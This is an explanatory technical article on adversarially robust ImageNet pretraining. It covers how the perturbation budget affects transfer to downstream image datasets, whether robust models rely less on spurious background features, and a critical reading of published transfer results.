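# Adversarially robust pretraining, spurious features and the choice of perturbation budget

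## Adversarial training, transfer learning and spurious features

Adversarially robust pretraining prepares an image classifier for reuse on other tasks. Engineers first train a neural network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They use adversarial training, which slightly alters the training images at every step in whatever way most increases the network's error. A fixed perturbation budget, written ε, limits how much each image may change. Engineers then adapt the network to a "downstream" task, such as telling aircraft models or bird species apart. A network pretrained this way is called a robust model, and one pretrained on unaltered images is called a standard model.

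Anyone who adapts robust models to new tasks has reason to ask whether they rely less on spurious features, such as the background behind an object, in those tasks. Another question is why models trained with smaller perturbation budgets often do better on tasks whose classes differ in fine detail.

The evidence on whether adversarial training reduces a model's reliance on backgrounds is mostly discouraging. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) directly tested twenty robust models and mostly found that they relied on backgrounds more than standard models did. Robust models do often transfer well. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that they matched or beat standard models on twelve image datasets, though a model can score well on a new task and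 still rely on backgrounds.

Smaller perturbation budgets do better on most datasets of full-resolution photographs. Salman and colleagues got their best results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose images are only 32 by 32 pixels, with budgets between 1 and 3. On the other ten datasets, budgets about ten times smaller tended to work better. They suggested that the difference depends on how fine-grained the classes are, since a model trained to ignore changes of size ε may also ignore class differences smaller than ε. This explanation is plausible but unsettled, because their supporting experiment varied image resolution, which they call a crude proxy for how fine-grained the classes are.

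### The two training objectives

Ordinary training looks for network weights θ that make the average loss small:

minimise over θ: E[ L(θ, x, y) ]

Here x is an image and y its correct label. The loss L is a number that grows as the network gives the correct label less probability, and E stands for the average over the data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as the same problem with one operation added:

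minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is a change to the image. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any change within the budget ε can cause, and training lowers the average of these maximum losses. At ε = 0 no change is possible, so the adversarial objective becomes the ordinary one.

The double bars stand for a norm, a measure of how large the change is. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the L2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes. The ImageNet models receive colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, with each of the 150,528 values on a scale from 0 to 1. In an image of this size, an L2 budget of 3 is enough to turn three pixels from black to white. If the same budget is spread evenly over the whole image, each value moves by less than 0.008, or about two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. An L-infinity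 budget of 2/255 also allows that even shift, but it cannot turn a pixel from black to white.

### Projected gradient descent

No formula gives the inner maximum for a neural network, because the loss rises and falls irregularly as the pixels change. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with a search called projected gradient descent. The search starts at the original image or at a random point within the budget. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows how to change each value so that the loss goes up, and takes a short step that way. If the step has left the permitted region, the search moves the image back to the nearest permitted point (the "projection"). Then it repeats. For an L-infinity budget, one step reads:

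xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π the projection. For an L2 budget the search divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs, and the projection shrinks any change longer than ε back to length ε. Salman and colleagues used three steps of length 2ε/3. Together these can cover a distance of 2ε, the full width of the permitted region.

Such a search could easily get stuck on a poor answer. Mądry and colleagues checked for this on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For each of several test images, they ran the search from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended at many altered images that were far apart, but the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. One run therefore finds a loss about as high as any other. This does not rule out a rare and much worse change that a gradient-based search fails to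 find. The experiments also used L-infinity budgets, whereas the main models of Salman and colleagues use L2.

In the outer minimisation, the training program replaces the training image with the altered image found by the search, then updates the weights as usual. The justification is that, under Danskin's theorem, the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient at the maximising point if certain conditions hold. Neural networks do not meet the convexity condition, and the search only approximates the maximising point, so the theorem motivates the method but does not prove that it works. With three search steps, each update takes roughly four times as much computing time as an ordinary one.

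### Fixed-feature and full-network transfer

Most of a trained classifier's layers turn an image into a list of numbers, called its features, and a final linear layer turns those numbers into a score for each class. In fixed-feature transfer, engineers freeze the pretrained weights, replace the final layer with a new one that has one output for each downstream class, and train only that layer. (In their experiments, Salman and colleagues froze the weights but not the running statistics that the network uses to normalise its internal signals.) Full-network transfer starts from the same pretrained weights but updates all of them on the downstream task.

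In both modes, Salman and colleagues trained on unaltered downstream images with the ordinary loss, so the pretraining budget ε can affect the downstream task only through the pretrained weights. That influence is strong with fixed features, because the new layer can reweight the frozen network's features but cannot recover details missing from them. In full-network transfer, the network can relearn those details, but it can also lose its robustness, which is why Moayeri and colleagues trained only a final layer in their bird experiments. A result about backgrounds in one mode may therefore not hold in the other.

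### Core and spurious features

A core feature is a property of the input that determines the true label, such as the shape of a bird. A spurious feature correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. The standard example is the Waterbirds dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new scenes. The task is to label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear against an ocean or a lake and 95% of landbirds against a forest, with the backgrounds swapped for the rest. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

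Label and background together define four groups, and a model's worst-group accuracy is its accuracy on the group where it does worst. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of a standard ImageNet-pretrained network on Waterbirds. The network classified every training image correctly and reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images, with the groups weighted as in training. Its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%, where random guessing would score 50%. When they stopped training after one pass through the data, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was only 6.7%. Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much a model relies on backgrounds, and worst-group accuracy can depend heavily on the length of training.

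Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call a rule of this kind a shortcut. A shortcut does well on test data that resemble the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. Their example is a network that recognises cows on grass but not on a beach. They also point out that people decide which solution is intended. If every cow in the training set stands on grass, the network cannot learn from the images alone that it should rely on the animal rather than the grass.

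### Three meanings of robustness

Researchers use the word "robustness" for several properties, and a model can have one without the others. Adversarial robustness, the target of adversarial training, is accuracy under small worst-case changes to the input. Robustness to corruptions is accuracy on images with blur, noise or similar damage that was not chosen to fool the model. Robustness to broken spurious correlations is accuracy when a correlation in the training data no longer holds, for example when waterbirds appear in forests. Researchers often group the last two as distributional robustness, meaning accuracy on test data that differ naturally from the training data.

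That grouping is too coarse for backgrounds. Blur degrades both the bird and the lake behind it, but the lake still predicts a waterbird. Moayeri and colleagues separated the two kinds of shift by comparing ImageNet accuracy with accuracy on ImageNet-C, which adds corruptions to ImageNet pictures, and on ObjectNet, for which workers photographed household objects in their own homes with new backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Because robust models have lower ImageNet accuracy, the useful measure is the ratio of accuracy on each shifted dataset to accuracy on ImageNet. This ratio was roughly constant across standard and robust models for ImageNet-C, but lower in robust models for ObjectNet. Backgrounds may not account for the whole drop, since ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint, but good results on corruptions clearly cannot replace a test of spurious features.

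### Non-robust features, and why backgrounds differ

The hope that adversarial training would reduce reliance on spurious features has a respectable source. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

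E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed change:

E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. It predicts the label, and a small change can reverse what it predicts.

To show that such features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 image slightly until a standard network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then labelled it with that class. A picture of a dog, for example, might now be labelled "cat". They trained new networks on these images alone and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. Accuracy was 63.3% when they chose the wrong classes at random and 43.7% when they mapped each class to one fixed wrong class, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. The 43.7% result is stronger evidence because,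 under random labels, robust features can carry a little information about the assigned class. Under the fixed scheme, every dog picture had the same wrong label, so a network that had learned from visible shapes would have given that label to dogs in the test as well. The slight alterations must therefore have carried real information about the classes.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a toy model to show what adversarial training does with such features. One strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, matches the label 95% of the time. There are also, say, 10,000 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.04 when the label is +1 and −0.04 when it is −1. Each weak feature alone barely predicts the label, but their average predicts it more than 99% of the time, and standard training relies on that average. If an attacker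 shifts every feature by 0.08 against the label, the weak features point the wrong way and accuracy falls below 1%. Adversarial training yields a classifier that uses the strong feature, which the shift barely changes, and scores 95% with or without the attack.

The optimistic argument is that adversarial training discourages features that small changes can reverse. People ignore such changes too, so a robust model should end up with features closer to those that people use, as Tsipras and colleagues argue. Some shortcuts are this fragile, including the almost invisible fine patterns that Geirhos and colleagues list.

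Later work complicates the first part of this account. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes "adversarial bugs", altered images that exploit a blind spot in one network without relying on predictive features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) divides non-robust features into dataset artefacts, which are independent of any robust feature, and small patterns entangled with robust features. A model that stops using these patterns may lose information about the object itself.

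The larger gap in the argument concerns backgrounds. A forest fills much of the picture, and an L2 budget of 3, spread evenly, shifts each pixel value by less than 1% of its range, which is too little to turn the forest into a lake. Adversarial training would discourage a network from detecting the forest through a fragile texture, but the network might still detect it in more robust ways. A background can therefore supply spurious features that are also, in the terms of Ilyas and colleagues, robustly useful, and the adversarial objective does not penalize them. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that the spurious features in their tests may differ from those that earlier researchers blamed for adversarial vulnerability. The direction of the effect also varies. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) found with synthetic data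 that L-infinity perturbations can sometimes reduce reliance on a spurious feature, depending on how strongly it correlates with the label and how easily each feature separates the classes.

The adversarial objective favors features that small perturbations cannot shift far, whether or not those features determine the label. It can therefore favor a spurious feature, such as the lake behind a duck. If the perturbation budget is large enough, it can also penalize reliance on core features, such as the faint markings that distinguish two similar species.

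## How the robust ImageNet models were trained and how well they transfer

Most of the evidence on transfer from robust models comes from forty networks that Salman and colleagues trained for their 2020 study and then released. For each of four architectures, they trained one standard network and nine robust ones, with L2 budgets of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 3 and 5. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks with 18 and 50 layers. WRN-50-2 and WRN-50-4 are versions of ResNet-50 that are two and four times as wide, so they compute more features at each layer. Training lasted 90 epochs, or passes through the ImageNet training images, with three search steps per update for the robust networks.

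At ε = 0.01, changing one colour value of one pixel by two and a half of its 255 steps uses the whole budget, whereas at ε = 5 an attacker could turn eight pixels from black to white.

Larger budgets reduce accuracy on ImageNet. The standard ResNet-50 classifies 75.80% of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 70.43% for the network trained at ε = 1 and 62.83% at ε = 3. A loss of 13 points should hurt transfer, because Kornblith, Shlens and Le had found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy generally do better on downstream tasks. But robust networks might still transfer better, because earlier work had shown that one can roughly reconstruct an image from their features and not from a standard network's. Salman and colleagues set out to learn which of these factors matters more.

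### Accuracy on twelve datasets

Salman and colleagues searched over training settings and architectures for each downstream dataset and each mode of transfer. For robust models, they also searched over perturbation budgets. They then compared the best standard result with the best robust one. The table gives these accuracies in per cent, averaged over three runs. For datasets with unequal class sizes, accuracy is reweighted so that large classes do not dominate.

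| Dataset | Classes | Fixed features, standard | Fixed features, robust | Full network, standard | Full network, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | aircraft models | 38.69 | 44.14 | 86.57 | 86.24 |
| Birdsnap | bird species | 48.35 | 50.72 | 75.71 | 76.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | animals and vehicles | 81.31 | 95.53 | 97.63 | 98.68 |
| CIFAR-100 | everyday things | 60.14 | 81.08 | 85.99 | 89.04 |
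| Caltech-101 | objects | 90.12 | 92.76 | 94.75 | 95.62 |
| Caltech-256 | objects | 82.78 | 85.08 | 86.55 | 87.62 |
| Cars | car models | 44.63 | 50.67 | 91.52 | 91.48 |
| DTD | textures | 70.09 | 70.37 | 75.80 | 76.93 |
| Flowers | flower species | 91.90 | 91.84 | 97.04 | 97.21 |
| Food | dishes | 65.79 | 69.26 | 88.64 | 89.12 |
| Pets | cat and dog breeds | 91.83 | 92.05 | 94.20 | 94.53 |
| SUN397 | scenes | 55.92 | 58.75 | 63.72 | 64.89 |

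The best score from a large search tends to be too high because it is partly luck. In the revised version of the paper, Salman and colleagues therefore reran each winning configuration ten times with new random seeds. They compared the averages with Welch's test, a significance test that does not assume equal variance in the two groups of runs. The new averages are close to the old ones. With fixed features, CIFAR-100 accuracy rises from 60.08% for the best standard model to 81.16% for the best robust model, while Pets accuracy rises only from 91.92% to 92.08%.

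With fixed features, the benefit of robust pretraining varies widely by dataset. It is very large on the two CIFAR datasets, about five or six points on Aircraft and Cars, and close to zero on DTD, Flowers and Pets. Most of the benefit disappears in full-network transfer, where only CIFAR-100 gains more than 1.2 points and the standard models are slightly ahead on Aircraft and Cars. One would expect this if fine-tuning lets a standard network learn most of what robust pretraining would have given it.

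Transfer mode often matters far more than the choice of pretraining. On Cars, updating the whole network instead of only the last layer raises the best standard model's accuracy from 44.63% to 91.52%. When full fine-tuning is feasible on such a task, a robust starting point offers little benefit.

A NeurIPS reviewer of Salman and colleagues' paper called the improvement marginal because it was below half a point on many datasets. In their published reply, Salman and colleagues said that the gains were consistent, that many lay outside the error bars, and that even a modest gain is surprising given how much worse the robust networks do on ImageNet. The last point is fair. The argument from consistency is weaker than it looks, because all twelve comparisons reuse the same few pretrained networks. Repeating the transfer stage with ten fresh seeds doesn't solve this, since an unusually good or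 bad ImageNet training run affects every repeat. For every standard network, there were also robust networks at nine perturbation budgets to choose from.

All of these figures are ordinary accuracy on test images that resemble the training images. This accuracy can be high even when a model relies heavily on backgrounds, as it was on Waterbirds. A gain in the table, even one of twenty points, could come from better recognition of the object, better use of the background, or both.

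### Object detection and segmentation

Salman and colleagues also used their ResNet-50s as the starting point for systems that locate objects. An object detection system draws a box around each object and names it, and an instance segmentation system also marks the object's outline. The usual score for both is average precision (AP), which ranges from 0 to 100 and is higher when a system finds the right objects and places them accurately.

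On the PASCAL VOC detection dataset, using the best robust network instead of the standard one raised box AP from 52.80 to 53.87. On the larger COCO dataset, box AP for detection rose from 39.80 to 40.07. For segmentation on COCO, box AP rose from 40.67 to 40.91 and mask AP, which scores the predicted outlines, rose from 36.92 to 37.08.

The COCO gains are small enough for chance to matter. A reviewer of Salman and colleagues' paper noted that COCO scores typically vary by up to about 0.3 between runs. The final COCO figures are averages over four runs, with standard deviations between 0.06 and 0.15. Averaging reduced the detection gain to 0.27, from 0.52 in an earlier set of results in Microsoft's *Adversarial robustness as a prior for better transfer learning*.

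Selection again favours the robust networks. On VOC, the 53.87 is the best result from twelve robust starting points, compared with the result from a single standard one, and Salman and colleagues report no measure of spread. On COCO, they first tried the robust networks with a shortened training schedule, then ran the full schedule on only the best three. They used the default settings of Detectron2, a software library for these tasks, without tuning them for any network. Those defaults suit a slightly different ResNet-50, and in the earlier results the library's own standard baseline for COCO detection still scored 0.07 higher than the best robust network. The experiments give some evidence that robust pretraining does not harm detection, but only weak evidence that it helps.

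### ImageNet accuracy at a fixed budget

Robust networks often transfer better than standard ones despite their lower ImageNet accuracy, which seems to contradict Kornblith, Shlens and Le's finding that more accurate ImageNet networks transfer better. Salman and colleagues propose that accuracy and robustness each improve transfer when the other is held fixed. Raising ε increases robustness but lowers accuracy, so it can make transfer better or worse.

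To test the first half of this, they trained six architectures at ε = 3 and fine-tuned them on downstream tasks. ImageNet accuracy ranged from 41.03% to 66.12%, and CIFAR-10 accuracy rose with it from 95.99% to 98.67%. A linear fit to the six points has an R² of 0.97, compared with 0.79 for standard networks of the same architectures. Robustness also makes a difference, since the most accurate robust network beats its standard counterpart on CIFAR-10, 98.67% to 97.84%, despite being 11 points worse on ImageNet.

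Salman and colleagues say the correlation is higher for robust networks than for standard ones. Their appendix supports this for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and, narrowly, Caltech-256. On the other four datasets with results, the correlation is lower for robust networks: 0.83 against 0.94 on Caltech-101, 0.79 against 0.91 on Cars, 0.72 against 0.87 on Pets and 0.38 against 0.44 on Flowers. The Flowers result is largely due to one robust network that reached only 26.98%, while the other five all exceeded 91%. Six points are also few for a regression. The correlation is still positive on every dataset, so methods that raise the ImageNet accuracy of robust networks without reducing their robustness should also make them transfer better.

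### Network width

Azizpour and colleagues had found that wider networks transfer worse. Salman and colleagues similarly found that the transfer accuracy of their standard networks levelled off or fell as width increased. On Aircraft with fixed features, the best standard network was the smallest of the four, ResNet-18. The robust networks, however, kept improving up to the widest one. Microsoft likewise reported that the gap between robust and standard networks tends to grow with width.

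A reviewer objected that the four networks Salman and colleagues tested were too few to support a general conclusion, and that the wider networks were also more complex overall, so width might not be the cause. In their NeurIPS reply, Salman and colleagues agreed that testing still wider networks would help, but said they lacked the computing power. They added that the levelling-off appeared across many datasets, particularly with fixed features, which they took as some indication that it is general.

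### The jump in the widest network's results

In the appendix tables, WRN-50-4 with fixed features scores 57.68% on CIFAR-100 after standard training and 72.88% after training with ε = 0.01. On Food, its score rises from 65.04% to 69.26%. ResNet-50's scores barely change between the same two settings. This discrepancy is odd, and it bears on both the width finding and the headline comparison.

Full-network transfer shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. These are the CIFAR-100 accuracies that Salman and colleagues give for it:

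| Architecture | ε = 0 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.13 | 82.36 | 84.25 |
| ResNet-50 | 85.02 | 85.20 | 87.10 |
| WRN-50-2 | 85.47 | 85.94 | 88.13 |
| WRN-50-4 | 85.99 | 88.70 | 89.04 |

The first three architectures gain little at ε = 0.01 and improve mostly at larger ε, whereas WRN-50-4 gains 2.71 points at ε = 0.01 and only 0.34 more by ε = 1.

Adversarial training is unlikely to have caused such a jump. A budget of 0.01, spread evenly over the image, changes each colour value by less than a hundredth of one of its 255 steps. If protection against such small changes produced much better features, the other three architectures should benefit too. More likely, the standard WRN-50-4 is unusually weak because its training run differed in some other way or went badly. This is an inference from the published tables, and Salman and colleagues do not appear to discuss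 the jump in the paper or in their reply to the reviewers.

Several of the headline gains come from the WRN-50-4. In full-network transfer, the best robust model beats the best standard one on ten of the twelve datasets, and on nine of those ten it is a WRN-50-4. On Birdsnap, Pets and SUN397, the best robust model is the WRN-50-4 trained at ε = 0.01, which is barely robust. The 69.26% for Food with fixed features comes from the same network.

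Without WRN-50-4, the full-network comparison across the other three architectures shows much smaller gains on several datasets. The gain falls from 0.84 to 0.11 points on Birdsnap, from 1.17 to 0.34 on SUN397, from 1.13 to 0.43 on DTD and from 0.48 to 0.03 on Food. Gains exceed half a point on only the two CIFAR and two Caltech datasets, compared with seven datasets when WRN-50-4 is included. The CIFAR gains hardly change, at about one point for CIFAR-10 and 2.66 for CIFAR-100.

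The large fixed-feature gains on CIFAR also appear without the widest network. Salman and colleagues trained ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s with L-infinity budgets. With fixed features, CIFAR-100 accuracy for these ResNet-50s rises from 55.57% without adversarial training to 77.17% at a budget of 4/255. Accuracy increases at most budgets up to that point, and the largest single gain again comes at the smallest budget.

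The claim about width is less well supported. At ε = 0 in the table above, WRN-50-4 is half a point ahead of WRN-50-2, but at ε = 0.01 it is almost three points ahead. If a network trained at ε = 0.01 is practically a standard network, then standard networks improve with width too, at least on this dataset. One badly trained network would do poorly on many datasets at once, so agreement across datasets doesn't settle the matter, though the reply suggests it does. Training the standard WRN-50-4 several more times with the same settings as the others would be the obvious check. Madry Lab's *robust-imagenet-models* (2023), a public release of the weights, includes the ε = 0.01 version for comparison.

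### A parallel study with fewer training images

Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion at the same time with a different design. In *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, they studied how the benefit depends on the amount of downstream data. They took four ResNet-50s from an earlier public release by Mądry's group: a standard one (76.13% ImageNet accuracy), one with an L2 budget of 3 (57.90%), and two with L-infinity budgets of 4/255 (62.42%) and 8/255 (47.91%). The pretraining used 20 search steps instead of three.

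Their transfer method lies between the two modes of Salman and colleagues. They retrained the last layer plus zero, one, three or nine of the preceding blocks of three convolutional layers, and froze the rest of the network. Retraining one or three blocks worked best. The six target datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (house numbers), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), and MNIST and KMNIST (handwritten characters). For each dataset, they drew random training subsets of 100 or more images and repeated the smaller runs up to 20 times, fine-tuning 14,400 models in total.

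Robust pretraining helped most when images were scarce. With three retrained blocks and the L2 network, Utrera and colleagues obtained these accuracies in per cent:

| Dataset | Training images | Standard | Robust (L2, ε = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 400 | 37.30 | 61.97 |
| SVHN | 6,400 | 82.63 | 90.46 |
| SVHN | 73,257 (all) | 95.33 | 96.02 |
| KMNIST | 400 | 52.45 | 71.65 |
| KMNIST | 60,000 (all) | 98.07 | 98.35 |
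| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 7.97 | 8.54 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,600 | 37.88 | 45.64 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 (all) | 78.49 | 79.24 |

The gains are largest on SVHN and KMNIST, whose images look least like ImageNet photographs. With one image per class, as in the smallest CIFAR-100 subset, both networks are nearly useless. With all the data, the advantage is below one point on every dataset, and a network trained from scratch does better than either on SVHN, MNIST and KMNIST. That comparison is not quite even, because the network trained from scratch could adjust all its layers. Robust networks also learned faster and were ahead after only 11 epochs of fine-tuning.

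To test whether the perturbations need to be adversarial, Utrera and colleagues trained two more ResNet-50s with the same L2 limit of 3, one with a single search step and one with random noise. Random noise improved transfer somewhat. A single adversarial step improved it clearly more, and 20 steps improved it only slightly more than one step did. The worst-case direction of the change therefore seems to matter, but solving the inner maximisation exactly does not.

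Utrera and colleagues also tried to find out what the networks had learned by using influence functions, which estimate how much each training image affected a given prediction. For CIFAR-10 test images, the most influential training image had the same label as the test image 78.6% of the time for the robust network and 55.1% for the standard one. The pairs often look alike. For a blue car, the robust network's most influential image was another blue car, while the standard network's was a red truck. They conclude that robust features carry more of the meaning that people would recognise. They may be right, but the test does not separate the object from its surroundings, so two car images could also match because both show a road.

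The two studies disagree with an earlier one, in which Shafahi and colleagues found that a robust ImageNet model with an L-infinity limit of 5 (presumably 5/255) did worse than a standard model on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Utrera and colleagues respond that their L2 network does better than the standard one. The choice of norm does not fully explain the disagreement, because their L-infinity network at 4/255 also beats the standard one on both datasets. At 8/255 their network falls behind, with 76.06% against 78.49% on the full CIFAR-100 training set, but the ResNet-50 that Salman and colleagues trained at 8/255 stays ahead in full-network transfer, with 86.21% against 84.75%. For budgets in this range, whether robust pretraining helps or hurts evidently depends on details of the pretraining or the fine-tuning.

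Utrera and colleagues prefer smaller perturbation budgets for CIFAR than for their other datasets. They argue that because CIFAR resembles ImageNet, low-level features remain useful for it, and a large budget would destroy them. They also suggest, as a question for later work, that robust models may transfer slightly worse when the downstream classes are closely related. This resembles the granularity hypothesis of Salman and colleagues.

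### Newer architectures

Later research has mostly tested whether robustness itself transfers to a new task. It tends not to when all the weights are fine-tuned. *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (Yamada and Otani, 2022) found that networks made robust on ImageNet lost their robustness on CIFAR-10 after full fine-tuning. More of the robustness transfers when the features are frozen. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) compared ResNet-based networks and found that vulnerability to attack on ImageNet strongly predicts vulnerability on the new task when only a linear layer is trained for it.

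*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in theory. It proves that a sufficiently deep, simplified transformer with adversarial pretraining can approach the lowest possible error under attack on new tasks from the same mathematical family. However, the transformer's accuracy on unaltered inputs can suffer, even with unlimited data. This setting is very different from photographs, so the possible loss of accuracy does not contradict the gains on CIFAR.

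Robust ImageNet models have since become much more accurate. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examines robust versions of ConvNeXt-L, a large modern convolutional network, and of two transformers, Swin-L and ViT-B/16, all with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. The robust ConvNeXt-L reaches 78.8% on unaltered ImageNet images, compared with 62.42% for the ResNet-50 that Utrera and colleagues used at the same budget. It is also more accurate than the standard ResNet-50s in both 2020 studies. If accuracy at a fixed budget predicts transfer as well as it did for the older networks, robust ConvNeXts should transfer considerably better than robust ResNets. Nobody appears to have published the twelve-dataset comparison needed to tell whether they would also transfer better than standard ConvNeXts.

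## Why a large perturbation budget can erase small class differences

Salman and colleagues use an imaginary dataset to explain why a large budget might hurt transfer. Every image is black except for one pixel, whose value is 0 in one class and δ in the other. A standard model should transfer perfectly to this task however small δ is, because the classes never overlap. A robust model has learned to ignore changes of size up to ε. If δ is smaller than ε, it ignores the difference between the classes, so it should transfer less well.

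The threshold is in fact half as high. Suppose adversarial training used these two classes directly. An attacker could raise the pixel from 0 to δ/2 in one class and lower it from δ to δ/2 in the other, which produces the same image for both labels and needs a budget of only δ/2. If the classes are equally common and the model gives this shared image a probability p of belonging to the brighter class, the average loss under attack is at least

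−½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p)

This loss is never below ln 2 (about 0.69), the loss of a model that ignores the pixel and always predicts 50%. Once ε reaches δ/2, using the pixel therefore can't lower the adversarial training loss. At smaller budgets, a cut-off at δ/2 still classifies every altered image correctly.

### How much a budget can hide

The same L2 budget allows a faint change everywhere or a strong change in a few places. At ε = 3, a change spread evenly over the image shifts each value by only about two of the 255 steps, but a concentrated one can shift 12 pixels by 0.5 on a 0–1 scale in every colour channel, since √(12 × 3 × 0.5²) = 3.

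Fine-grained classes often fall between these extremes, differing in a small patch such as the bar on a bird's wing. If two images differ only in a patch of k pixels, by c in each channel, they are c·√(3k) apart. For a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, that is about 17c. The table gives the resulting limits in steps out of 255.

| Budget ε | Even change to the whole image | Patch difference an attacker can remove | Patch difference at which two classes can meet halfway |
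|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 7.4 | 15 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 15 | 29 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 44 | 88 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 74 | 147 |

At ε = 0.1, an attacker can hide only patch differences that are hard for a person to see. At ε = 3, perturbations can make images from the two classes identical even if the patch differs by a third of the full brightness range, an obvious difference. A budget that looks negligible when spread over the whole photograph can therefore be large compared with the one marking that identifies a species.

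### Enlarging small images

ImageNet networks take large images as input, so engineers enlarge small ones before transfer. Enlarging a 32 by 32 image sevenfold turns each pixel into a block of 49. This multiplies squared distances between images by 49 and L2 distances by seven, so a budget of 3 after enlargement matches one of about 0.43 before it. The published code of Salman and colleagues instead enlarges test images to 256 by 256 and keeps the central 224 by 224, so the factor is eight and the matching budget is 0.375.

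These factors assume that enlarging an image copies its pixels. Bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring pixels, keeps nearly the full factor for broad differences but only about two thirds for a difference in a single pixel. With either method, the same ε hides less of a CIFAR image than of a full-resolution photograph, which could help explain why larger budgets work best for CIFAR.

Enlargement has no such effect on L-infinity distances, because copying a pixel does not increase the largest single change. If enlargement is why large L2 budgets work better for CIFAR, the advantage of large budgets should shrink or disappear under L-infinity. Salman and colleagues report L-infinity transfer results only for the two CIFAR datasets, so their experiments do not test this.

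### Distances between real photographs

In the one-pixel dataset, the distance between two images from different classes is also the smallest change that turns one class into the other. For real photographs, the distance is much larger than that smallest change. Two unrelated photographs whose values have the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.25 are about 137 apart in L2 distance. Pictures of two sparrow species are far apart because of pose, lighting and background, even if the birds themselves differ only by a faint stripe.

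Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the first quantity in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* by finding, for each image, the closest training image with a different label under the L-infinity norm. The table shows the smallest of these distances alongside typical perturbation budgets.

| Dataset | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Typical budget | Training distance ÷ budget |
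|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 | 36 |

The comparison excludes a handful of duplicates and noisy images, including three of the 73,257 training images in SVHN. Every remaining distance is more than twice the budget, so no attacker could make two of these images identical by perturbing each within the budget.

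Yang and colleagues call classes r-separated if examples from different classes are always at least 2r apart, the same factor of two as in the one-pixel example. They prove that for r-separated classes there is a classifier that is perfectly accurate and robust up to r. It measures the distance from an image to every possible member of each class and picks the class with the closest member. This classifier is robust because an image that moves by less than r stays closer to its own class than to any other. They conclude that the usual loss of accuracy from adversarial training is not inherent in the data.

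The theorem shows that a robust classifier exists, but training may not find it. When Yang and colleagues included the CIFAR-10 test images in the training data, the network classified 99.99% of those images correctly under attack. Ordinary adversarial training, without access to the test images, reached 43.51% under attack and 83.51% on unaltered images. Adversarial training can therefore reduce accuracy on new images even when the classes are widely separated.

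The measurements are also weak evidence about fine-grained photographs. Restricted ImageNet groups a subset of ImageNet classes into nine broad categories, so a classifier doesn't have to tell closely related species apart. An L-infinity distance of 0.18 only guarantees an L2 distance of at least 0.18, because the images could differ in a single pixel value. *OCCAM* (2024) extends the finding to the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, using the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms and the feature spaces of several networks. It reports that images from different classes are typically well separated, with only four duplicates under different labels among 40,000 training images. But these are still distances between whole images, and most of the distance has nothing to do with the label.

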